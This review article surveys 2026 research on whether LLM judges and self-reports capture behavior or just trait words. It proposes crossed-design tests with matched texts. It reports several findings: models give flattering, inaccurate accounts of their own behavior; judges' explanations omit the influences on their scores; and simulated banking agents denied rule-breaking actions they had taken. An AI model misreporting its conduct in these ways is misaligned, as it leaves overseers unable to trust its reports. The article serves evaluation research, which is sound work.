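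The study tested six small or mid-sized models and three of the strongest models of 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the last three with and without reasoning. The table shows how well different sources predicted the situations in which a model would show a given behavior more often.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
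| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

A model's account of itself was thus no more accurate than its account of AI agents in general. It was also more flattering, since models given only a description of the situation predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. If most models give the same favorable account, a judge that believes it will give them all high scores and won't be able to rank them.

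The strongest models did not predict their own behavior detectably better than the smaller ones, but that comparison used only four evaluations, and Blandfort and Pawar can't rule out a small improvement. Their correlations are across situations for a single model, while Contreras compared different models. A model could be wrong about when it gives in to users and still be right that it does so less than its competitors. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also examined each model separately, comparing its ratings of statements about itself with its behavior in scenarios based on those statements. For several traits, a model generally had lower behavior scores in the scenarios based on statements it had rated higher.

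Self-reports do somewhat better on everyday working habits. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) first looked for differences between models on one set of tasks. When asked how to limit a child's tablet use, for example, Claude asked about the device, while GPT immediately gave instructions for several devices. The researchers then recorded how 18 models handled 86 other everyday tasks, and a language model labeled each record on 23 such aspects of conduct. Fourteen of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about what they usually do. Their answers matched their most common behavior on 50.9% of the aspects, compared with 33.3% for random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra did best at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 worst at 34.8%.

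The models often behaved alike, so one that described a typical assistant would also have scored above the 33.3% expected from random answering. Song and colleagues didn't test for this, although Blandfort and Pawar did.

One experiment tested which habits an instruction can change. For each of 23 aspects of behavior, Gemma 4 31B was told to adopt the behavior it showed least often. On average, the share of records showing the requested behavior rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, while citing sources throughout the answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. A model can add symbols to any answer, but it needs to have sources in order to cite them throughout. A judge that gave much weight to surface features such as symbols could conclude that an instruction had changed a model thoroughly when most of its habits were the same.

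### When self-reports do predict behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, thought the earlier test had been too hard. Even in people, Big Five traits only weakly predict particular acts, and the models had answered the questionnaire and done the tasks in separate conversations. The new study used 11 models and the same four kinds of task, and compared general questionnaire items with specific ones.

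The specific items came from the psychological theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's intention to perform it and related attitudes. On the Big Five Inventory, a model reports whether it is "someone who is cautious", while on a specific item it reports whether it intends to flip cards carefully in this particular game. Each specific questionnaire had two versions with opposite policies, such as judging independently or deferring to others when uncertain. For each model, the researchers correlated the answers with behavior over about 54 runs.

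| Task | Specific items, same conversation | Specific items, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, models' specific statements of intention correlated with their behavior at an average of 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the 0.47 typical of people. General trait descriptions were much weaker evidence. Even in the same conversation, the most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behavior on these tasks at only 0.06 or 0.07.

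Part of this success comes from the questionnaire influencing the behavior. A question about deferring to others stays in the conversation and can work as a mild instruction to defer. This seems to fully explain the result for sycophancy. The models gave similar self-reports in both settings, but their behavior in one setting didn't predict their behavior in the other (correlation −0.02). Honesty held up better, perhaps because a model's confidence depends less on the questions it has just answered.

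For implicit bias, models tended to make more stereotyped word associations when they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to how people can strengthen a bias by trying to suppress it, and suggest that safety training changes what models report more than what they associate. A judge that relied on these self-reports would rank the runs in roughly the reverse of the correct order.

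Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the most human-like model in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play steadied their self-reports but didn't produce a clear positive correlation in any of the other nine.

These results suggest that a model's claim about itself is more useful to a judge when the conduct follows in the same text. If a model writes that it will check the van booking before planning the move, writing that may make it more likely to check, and a judge could reasonably give the sentence some weight. The sentence is weaker evidence about what the model will do for the next user. "I am extremely organized" is more like a Big Five item, and such items predicted almost nothing in either setting, though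 none of the four tasks tested whether a model was organized.

Kocielnik and colleagues report that models with different self-reports also behave differently, and they consider self-reports useful for choosing between models. But Contreras found hardly any such relationship for four of his five traits. He had more models and human raters, while Kocielnik and colleagues measured behavior directly in tasks, so they may disagree because they measured different kinds of behavior.

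### A trained character in chat and in email

Training changes a model more permanently than an instruction does, so one might expect a trained character to appear in everything the model writes. Maiya and colleagues inferred traits from replies to avoid relying on self-reports. They released their character-trained models and classifiers that recognize the characters, and researchers have since used both to test whether the characters carry over from chat to email.

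They tested ten characters, such as "loving" and "sarcastic", in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. In chat, the classifiers recognized the characters with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.94, almost as high as Maiya and colleagues had found. The researchers then gave each model a task and tools that returned simulated results, and let it work until it sent an email. When the classifiers saw only the text of these emails, their F1 scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

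Some of the character did survive, since guessing among the classifiers' 11 characters would score about 0.09 and models without character training scored close to that. Models trained only on the teacher's replies scored 0.18 to 0.26 on emails, so the later training on self-descriptions and conversations with themselves helped in this setting too.

The scorer was a classifier trained on chat replies rather than a prompted judge. If it recognized the loving character by words such as "gently", it could miss the same character in an email that expressed concern in other words. Part of the drop may therefore be the classifier's failure on an unfamiliar kind of text. Asking people to identify the characters in the emails would help measure that part.

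The email format may also matter, whether or not the model is using tools. An assistant writing on a user's behalf has good reason to leave out its own sarcasm. The researchers could check this by asking the same models for the same emails in ordinary chat.

They scored only the wording of the emails, partly because testing the models' choice of tools would probably have required a separate scenario for each character. A classifier trained to recognize a style of writing could easily miss a loving model that writes a plain email but still warns the recipient about a mistake.

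## How to test whether a judge rewards words or behavior

A researcher could test whether a judge would miss that warning too by writing the email with and without the warning, and each version with and without a loving phrase. A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary trait words and behavior independently.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test, in which they gave simulated users opposite behaviors. For each of ten attributes, such as politeness or how heavily someone comments their code, they ran five personas at each pole in four settings (surveys, chat, websites and apps). The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each persona had behaved as assigned and had to quote the behavior it relied on. The published quotes show behavior. For example, one polite persona writes "Might I kindly ask that you resend the document", and an impolite one "Hey, you forgot the attachment.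 Again." But the researchers didn't vary whether a persona also called itself polite, and nobody compared the 400 verdicts with human ratings.

The 366 successes came from personas that Opus 4.8 itself played. When GPT-5.6-sol played them, the same judge counted 317. Much of the gap is probably a real difference in performance, because GPT-5.6-sol failed all 20 trials that called for a long-winded persona. But a judge may also find it easier to recognize behavior in writing like its own.

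### Four matched texts

A crossed design varies two things separately and tests every combination. For trait words and behavior, that takes four texts. Here is an invented set for conscientiousness:

| | Behavior not shown | Behavior shown |
|---|---|---|
| Trait not named | I'm a left-handed person. The van comes at nine; I moved on Tuesday last time. The boxes have a shop name on each. | I'm a left-handed person. The van comes at nine; I rang on Tuesday to check. The boxes have a room name on each. |
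| Trait named | I'm an organized person. The van comes at nine; I moved on Tuesday last time. The boxes have a shop name on each. | I'm an organized person. The van comes at nine; I rang on Tuesday to check. The boxes have a room name on each. |

All four texts have the same number of words because everything that names or shows the trait has a neutral counterpart of the same length. The texts on the left give no sign of disorganization. A muddled plan, like the one in which the writer intends to load the kitchen before packing it, would instead test whether a judge still credits a claim that the behavior contradicts.

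Three numbers summarize the scores:

naming effect = [(named only − neither) + (both − shown only)] / 2

showing effect = [(shown only − neither) + (both − named only)] / 2

interaction = (both − shown only) − (named only − neither)

The naming effect is the number of points that the trait word adds on average, and the showing effect is the number that the behavior adds. The interaction measures whether the trait word adds more or less when the behavior is also there. Suppose a judge and a group of people rate the four texts from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

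| | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| Named only | 60 | 35 |
| Shown only | 55 | 65 |
| Both | 85 | 80 |
| Naming effect | 35 | 15 |
| Showing effect | 30 | 45 |
| Interaction | −10 | 0 |

The trait word raises the judge's score by 40 points when the behavior is absent (60 − 20) and by 30 points when it is present (85 − 55), so the average naming effect is 35 points and the interaction is −10. The word raises people's scores by 15 points in both cases. On average, the word therefore adds 20 points more to the judge's scores than to people's, and the behavior adds 15 points less. The judge also scores the named-only text above the shown-only text, while people score the shown-only text much higher.

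The gap between those two texts equals the naming effect minus the showing effect, whatever the interaction. It is 5 points for the judge and −30 for people. A developer who trains a model on the texts a judge scores highest should care most about this gap, because it determines which of the two texts the model learns to imitate. The interaction is harder to interpret, because the judge may give a claim less weight once it has better evidence, or it may have less room to raise a score that is already high.

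The effects also depend on how strong the claim and the behavior are. "I'm the most organized person you'll ever meet" might add more points than "I'm an organized person", and describing a full inventory might add more than describing one phone call. A naming effect of 35 therefore means little until people have rated the same texts. But people can also give trait words too much credit, and these texts have no real writer whose conscientiousness could be measured, so the design can show which cues a judge uses but not whether those cues are valid.

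A single set of four texts would prove little, because judges don't always repeat their scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges score the same texts twice with identical instructions. Between 64% and 98% of the scores matched, depending on the judge and the texts, even with random sampling turned off. A researcher would need many sets, covering several traits and situations, and should have the judge score every text more than once. Each text should also go in a separate conversation, so that the judge can't compare the versions and guess what the experiment is about.

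### Controls

A high naming effect can have causes other than the trait word, which further versions of the texts can rule out.

| Control | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length and fluency | Replace "organized" with "left-handed" instead of deleting the sentence | Credit for longer or smoother texts |
| Synonyms | "I'm a methodical person" | A response only to the exact word in the prompt |
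| Words for other traits | "I'm a generous person" | Credit for any favorable self-description |
| Denied traits | "I'm not an organized person" | Credit for the word regardless of what the sentence means |
| Quoted speech | Dana says, "I'm an organized person" | Credit to the writer for a claim about somebody else |
| Several writing models | Texts from three companies' models and from people | Effects of one model's stock phrases, or of a judge's taste for its own style |
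| Human raters | People score the same texts | Mistaking a reasonable use of self-description for an error |

Length can change a result even when researchers only count words. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared people and language models using a list of words for hedging and empathy. People scored higher mainly because they hedged more, so the count was not evidence of greater empathy. The difference no longer met the study's threshold for significance when the researchers compared only turns of similar length.

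Synonyms help to show what the judge is responding to. If "methodical" adds far fewer points than "organized", the judge is probably matching the wording of its prompt. If both add the same, it is more likely responding to the claim of being organized. *QUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judge to score concepts rather than exact terms, which is sensible for checking whether a science answer is right. The same instruction wouldn't stop a personality judge from rewarding claims instead of behavior, because "I'm a methodical person" also conveys the concept of being organized.

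Adding words for other traits tests whether the judge's scores reflect the good-versus-bad factor that appears consistently in human ratings. If calling oneself generous raises a conscientiousness score almost as much as calling oneself organized, the judge is rewarding a good impression. A denial such as "I'm not organized" should usually lower the score a little, though not by much when the behavior contradicts it, as when someone writes "I'm hopeless at this sort of thing" above a careful packing list. If a denial raises the score, the judge is responding to the trait word without taking account of the "not".

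Other judges can't replace human raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five judges from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim identified the parts of a scoring guide that the judges disagreed on most and had Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (−0.007). For medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' criteria.

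The human raters need the same information as the judge. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of deception in the party game Werewolf, scored players' statements by counting keywords and also collected ratings from people and a language model. All the raters used the same scoring guide and saw only the statement. For the moving plans, each person should see only one version from each set, since anyone who sees all four will notice that "organized" appears in only some of them. The sample also has to include ordinary texts, unlike the extreme pairs that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used.

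### Effects of the scoring guide

A judge's score can also depend on parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the text being judged. Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers on a rating scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, but left the descriptions unchanged. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 98% of the time when it repeated the original task, but only 81% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4's agreement fell much less, from 86% to 82%. Agreement was lower after the reversal in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset.

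Averaging the scores from both directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, though never by more than 0.04. A trait judge could do the same by scoring each text twice, once on a scale where 5 means very organized and once on a scale where 5 means very disorganized. This doubles the number of scoring runs.

The wording of a criterion alone can also predict the judge's verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict whether a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would find that a medical answer met a given criterion. Given only the criterion, the classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, against 50% for guessing. Words like "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge found unmet. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier can learn which ones, so this result isn't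 necessarily evidence of bias.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answers. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both answers right for 37.7% of the criteria, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It got both wrong for 17.8% and gave the two answers the same verdict for the rest.

The same study also reversed the criterion while keeping the answer unchanged. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. These low rates don't necessarily show that the judge was wrong, because in nearly all the other cases it found that the answer met neither version of the criterion, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions an ambulance neither recommends calling one nor advises against it, and a reply about the weather is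 neither brave nor cowardly.

If a phrase in the scoring guide raises all four scores in the crossed design by 10 points, the naming and showing effects stay the same, because both are differences between scores. But a phrase that makes the judge more responsive to trait words would change the naming effect, so a researcher should have the judge score the four texts with more than one version of the guide.

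Scoring the same answers again with an unchanged guide gives the baseline for this comparison. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical test, 7.3% of verdicts changed when researchers regraded the same answers with the same criteria, and 17.7% changed when the criteria were reworded. Some of the changes under the new wording were intended. For example, one original criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it, while 48 met the Japanese version.

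### Influences that judges don't mention

A judge's explanation of its score can leave out what affected the score, so asking for one is much easier than writing matched texts but less reliable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a note that its author was educated or uneducated, and then swapped the labels. The table shows how much the swap changed the share of choices for the first text across 100 pairs, and how often the judge's reason mentioned the label.

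| Labels | Judge | Texts | Change in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

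A judge's explanations are a poor guide to which labels influence its choices. Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on a date it never mentioned, while Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity, which hardly affected its choices. The judges didn't respond to every label, since labels for the author's gender changed choices by no more than 6 points for any of them.

The education labels come close to measuring a naming effect, because they add a word about the writer without changing the writing. For stories, the labels produced a change of between 8 points (GPT-4o) and 74 points (Qwen3-235B). However, the researchers supplied the label, not the writer, and the judge was choosing the better story rather than rating a trait. None of the six judges is among the strongest models of late 2026. Still, a judge may explain a high score by praising a plan's thoroughness when it gave the score partly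 for the word "organized", and the only way to detect this is to change the text and compare the scores.

### Rubrics that list acts

One remedy is to give the judge a list of acts, such as confirming bookings and labeling boxes, instead of adjectives. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), the judge's prompt described behavior at both poles of each trait. Researchers changed individual features of a model's activations, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking judged whether the model's replies changed in line with the trait. The judge accepted 286 of 723 features, while three psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that the judge also accepted. The judge found 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the features that it accepted.

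A description of behavior evidently wasn't enough to make this judge strict. It may still have helped, but only a comparison with an adjective-only prompt could show that. The main drawback of using a list is that no list is complete. Someone who plans a move in an unusual but effective way would get little credit, and a model trained on the scores could learn to mention labeled boxes as easily as to call itself organized.

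A prompt can also state what the judge must ignore. The one in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) has a space for features that must not affect the score, and asks for a rating of observable evidence from 0 to 4. A researcher could list the writer's claims about himself there. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the judge can decline to score a persona if the dialogue provides no real evidence about it, which should reduce guessing but leaves some texts without a score. Having the judge score the four matched texts with and without such instructions would show whether it follows them.

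### Hiding the trait name

If the word "organized" doesn't appear in the prompt, the judge can't match it directly to the text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that a single word in the prompt can strongly affect a judge's scores. Researchers gave Llama and Qwen judges an attitude toward an animal and had them score material, such as numbers, that couldn't name any animal. The direction of the score differences depended mainly on which animal the prompt named, and the attitude toward it mostly affected their size. When the prompts named two animals and swapped only the attitude words, the differences shrank by 82% to 94% in three tests.

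Naming both poles of a trait might therefore remove part of the problem without hiding anything, although scoring numbers is very different from scoring personality. Nobody seems to have tested whether hiding a trait's name makes trait ratings more accurate. Geng and colleagues kept the pole names out of their situations but gave them to the judge. Hiding the name also makes the question vaguer. A judge asked only whether somebody "plans ahead and finishes things" might rate ambition instead, or might infer that the question is about conscientiousness and respond to the word "organized" anyway.

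### Requiring quoted conduct

A judge that must quote behavior before giving a high score can't justify that score with a general impression. The best evidence for this requirement comes from ratings of essays, summaries and short descriptions of data. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, turned a scoring guide into a fixed checklist. The judge marked each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cited evidence from the text. A program then checked the citations. The researchers used 200 human-scored texts to adjust the judge's scores to the human scale.

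Without the evidence requirement, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores was 0.02 to 0.05 lower on all four datasets, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large errors more. These drops are about the size of the standard errors, so the benefit of requiring evidence is uncertain even for essays. Requiring evidence also makes each score more expensive, because the judge has to generate more text.

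When a judge is asked to quote evidence for a trait, the instruction has to specify behavior, because "I'm an organized person" is also an accurate quote. *LegalWorld* (2026) instructs its judge to summarize one or two concrete behaviors and to use only the chat record. A program can verify that a quoted sentence is in the text, but not that it shows the trait or that the score depended on it. To test whether the score depended on it, a researcher could delete the sentence and have the judge score the text again.

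If a log records what a model did, a judge can score the model's claims and its conduct separately. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), AI agents handled 3,120 simulated banking cases, and two judges compared each agent's messages with its recorded actions. A separate automatic check found that agents claimed an action they hadn't taken in only 0.1% of cases. But in 26.1% of the 287 cases where an agent had broken a rule, both judges found that it denied the action it had taken. The customer's scripted follow-up was worded as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denials. To check the judges, the author also labeled 100 cases without seeing their labels.

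The same comparison can let a judge credit honest self-description. A prompt in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) has the judge compare a description of a person with records of that person's behavior and list exaggerated phrases, including "always" unless the records clearly show a repeated pattern. A judge could then credit "I always confirm bookings" when the records show ten confirmed bookings. A single email or essay usually has no such record to check against.

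### Masking trait words

Masking keeps the judge from using trait words, but it works better as a test than as a remedy. Harbison and Goel showed that a broad mask also removes behavior. Even a narrow one would turn "I organized the boxes by room" into "I ___ the boxes by room", which hides part of what the writer did. A judge might also guess the missing word when it reads "I'm an ___ person" in a conscientiousness test. Replacing the word with a neutral one, as in the matched texts, avoids the blank, but someone has to edit every text.

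Masking also removes accurate statements that writers make about themselves. How much this matters depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) analyzed 16,975 messages and found that people's self-reported empathy was unrelated to their skill at expressing it. A judge that measures how well someone comforts a friend would therefore lose little by ignoring "I'm a very empathetic person". But that statement could be the best evidence of how much she feels for the friend, because people may feel a great deal and write about it clumsily.

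### Scoring choices in tasks

A researcher can avoid judging prose by giving a model a decision and recording what it does. Han and colleagues, for example, counted how many cards a model turned over. Such tasks can reveal behavior that a model's self-description would not. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, models agreed that one should think before acting but often recommended impulsive actions.

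*Consistent but Biased* (2026) shows that researchers can also measure the effect of trait words in a prompt by counting choices, without asking a judge how cautious the model sounds. A language model chaired a simulated medical team and decided whether to operate or order more tests. It ordered an average of 2.8 tests with neutral instructions, 4.2 when the prompt only described it as avoidant, and 5.1 when the prompt also gave explicit rules for behavior.

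But not every described tendency appeared in the chair's decisions. In one description, the chair was inclined to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. Its decisions didn't show this tendency, so a judge that scored the chair from that description would have been wrong.

Tasks take a lot of work because each trait needs several of its own, and a task that fits the trait badly can make a model look inconsistent when it isn't. Some traits, such as warmth, consist largely of how a person talks to others. Whether a reply is warm depends partly on its wording, so a person or a model still has to read it.
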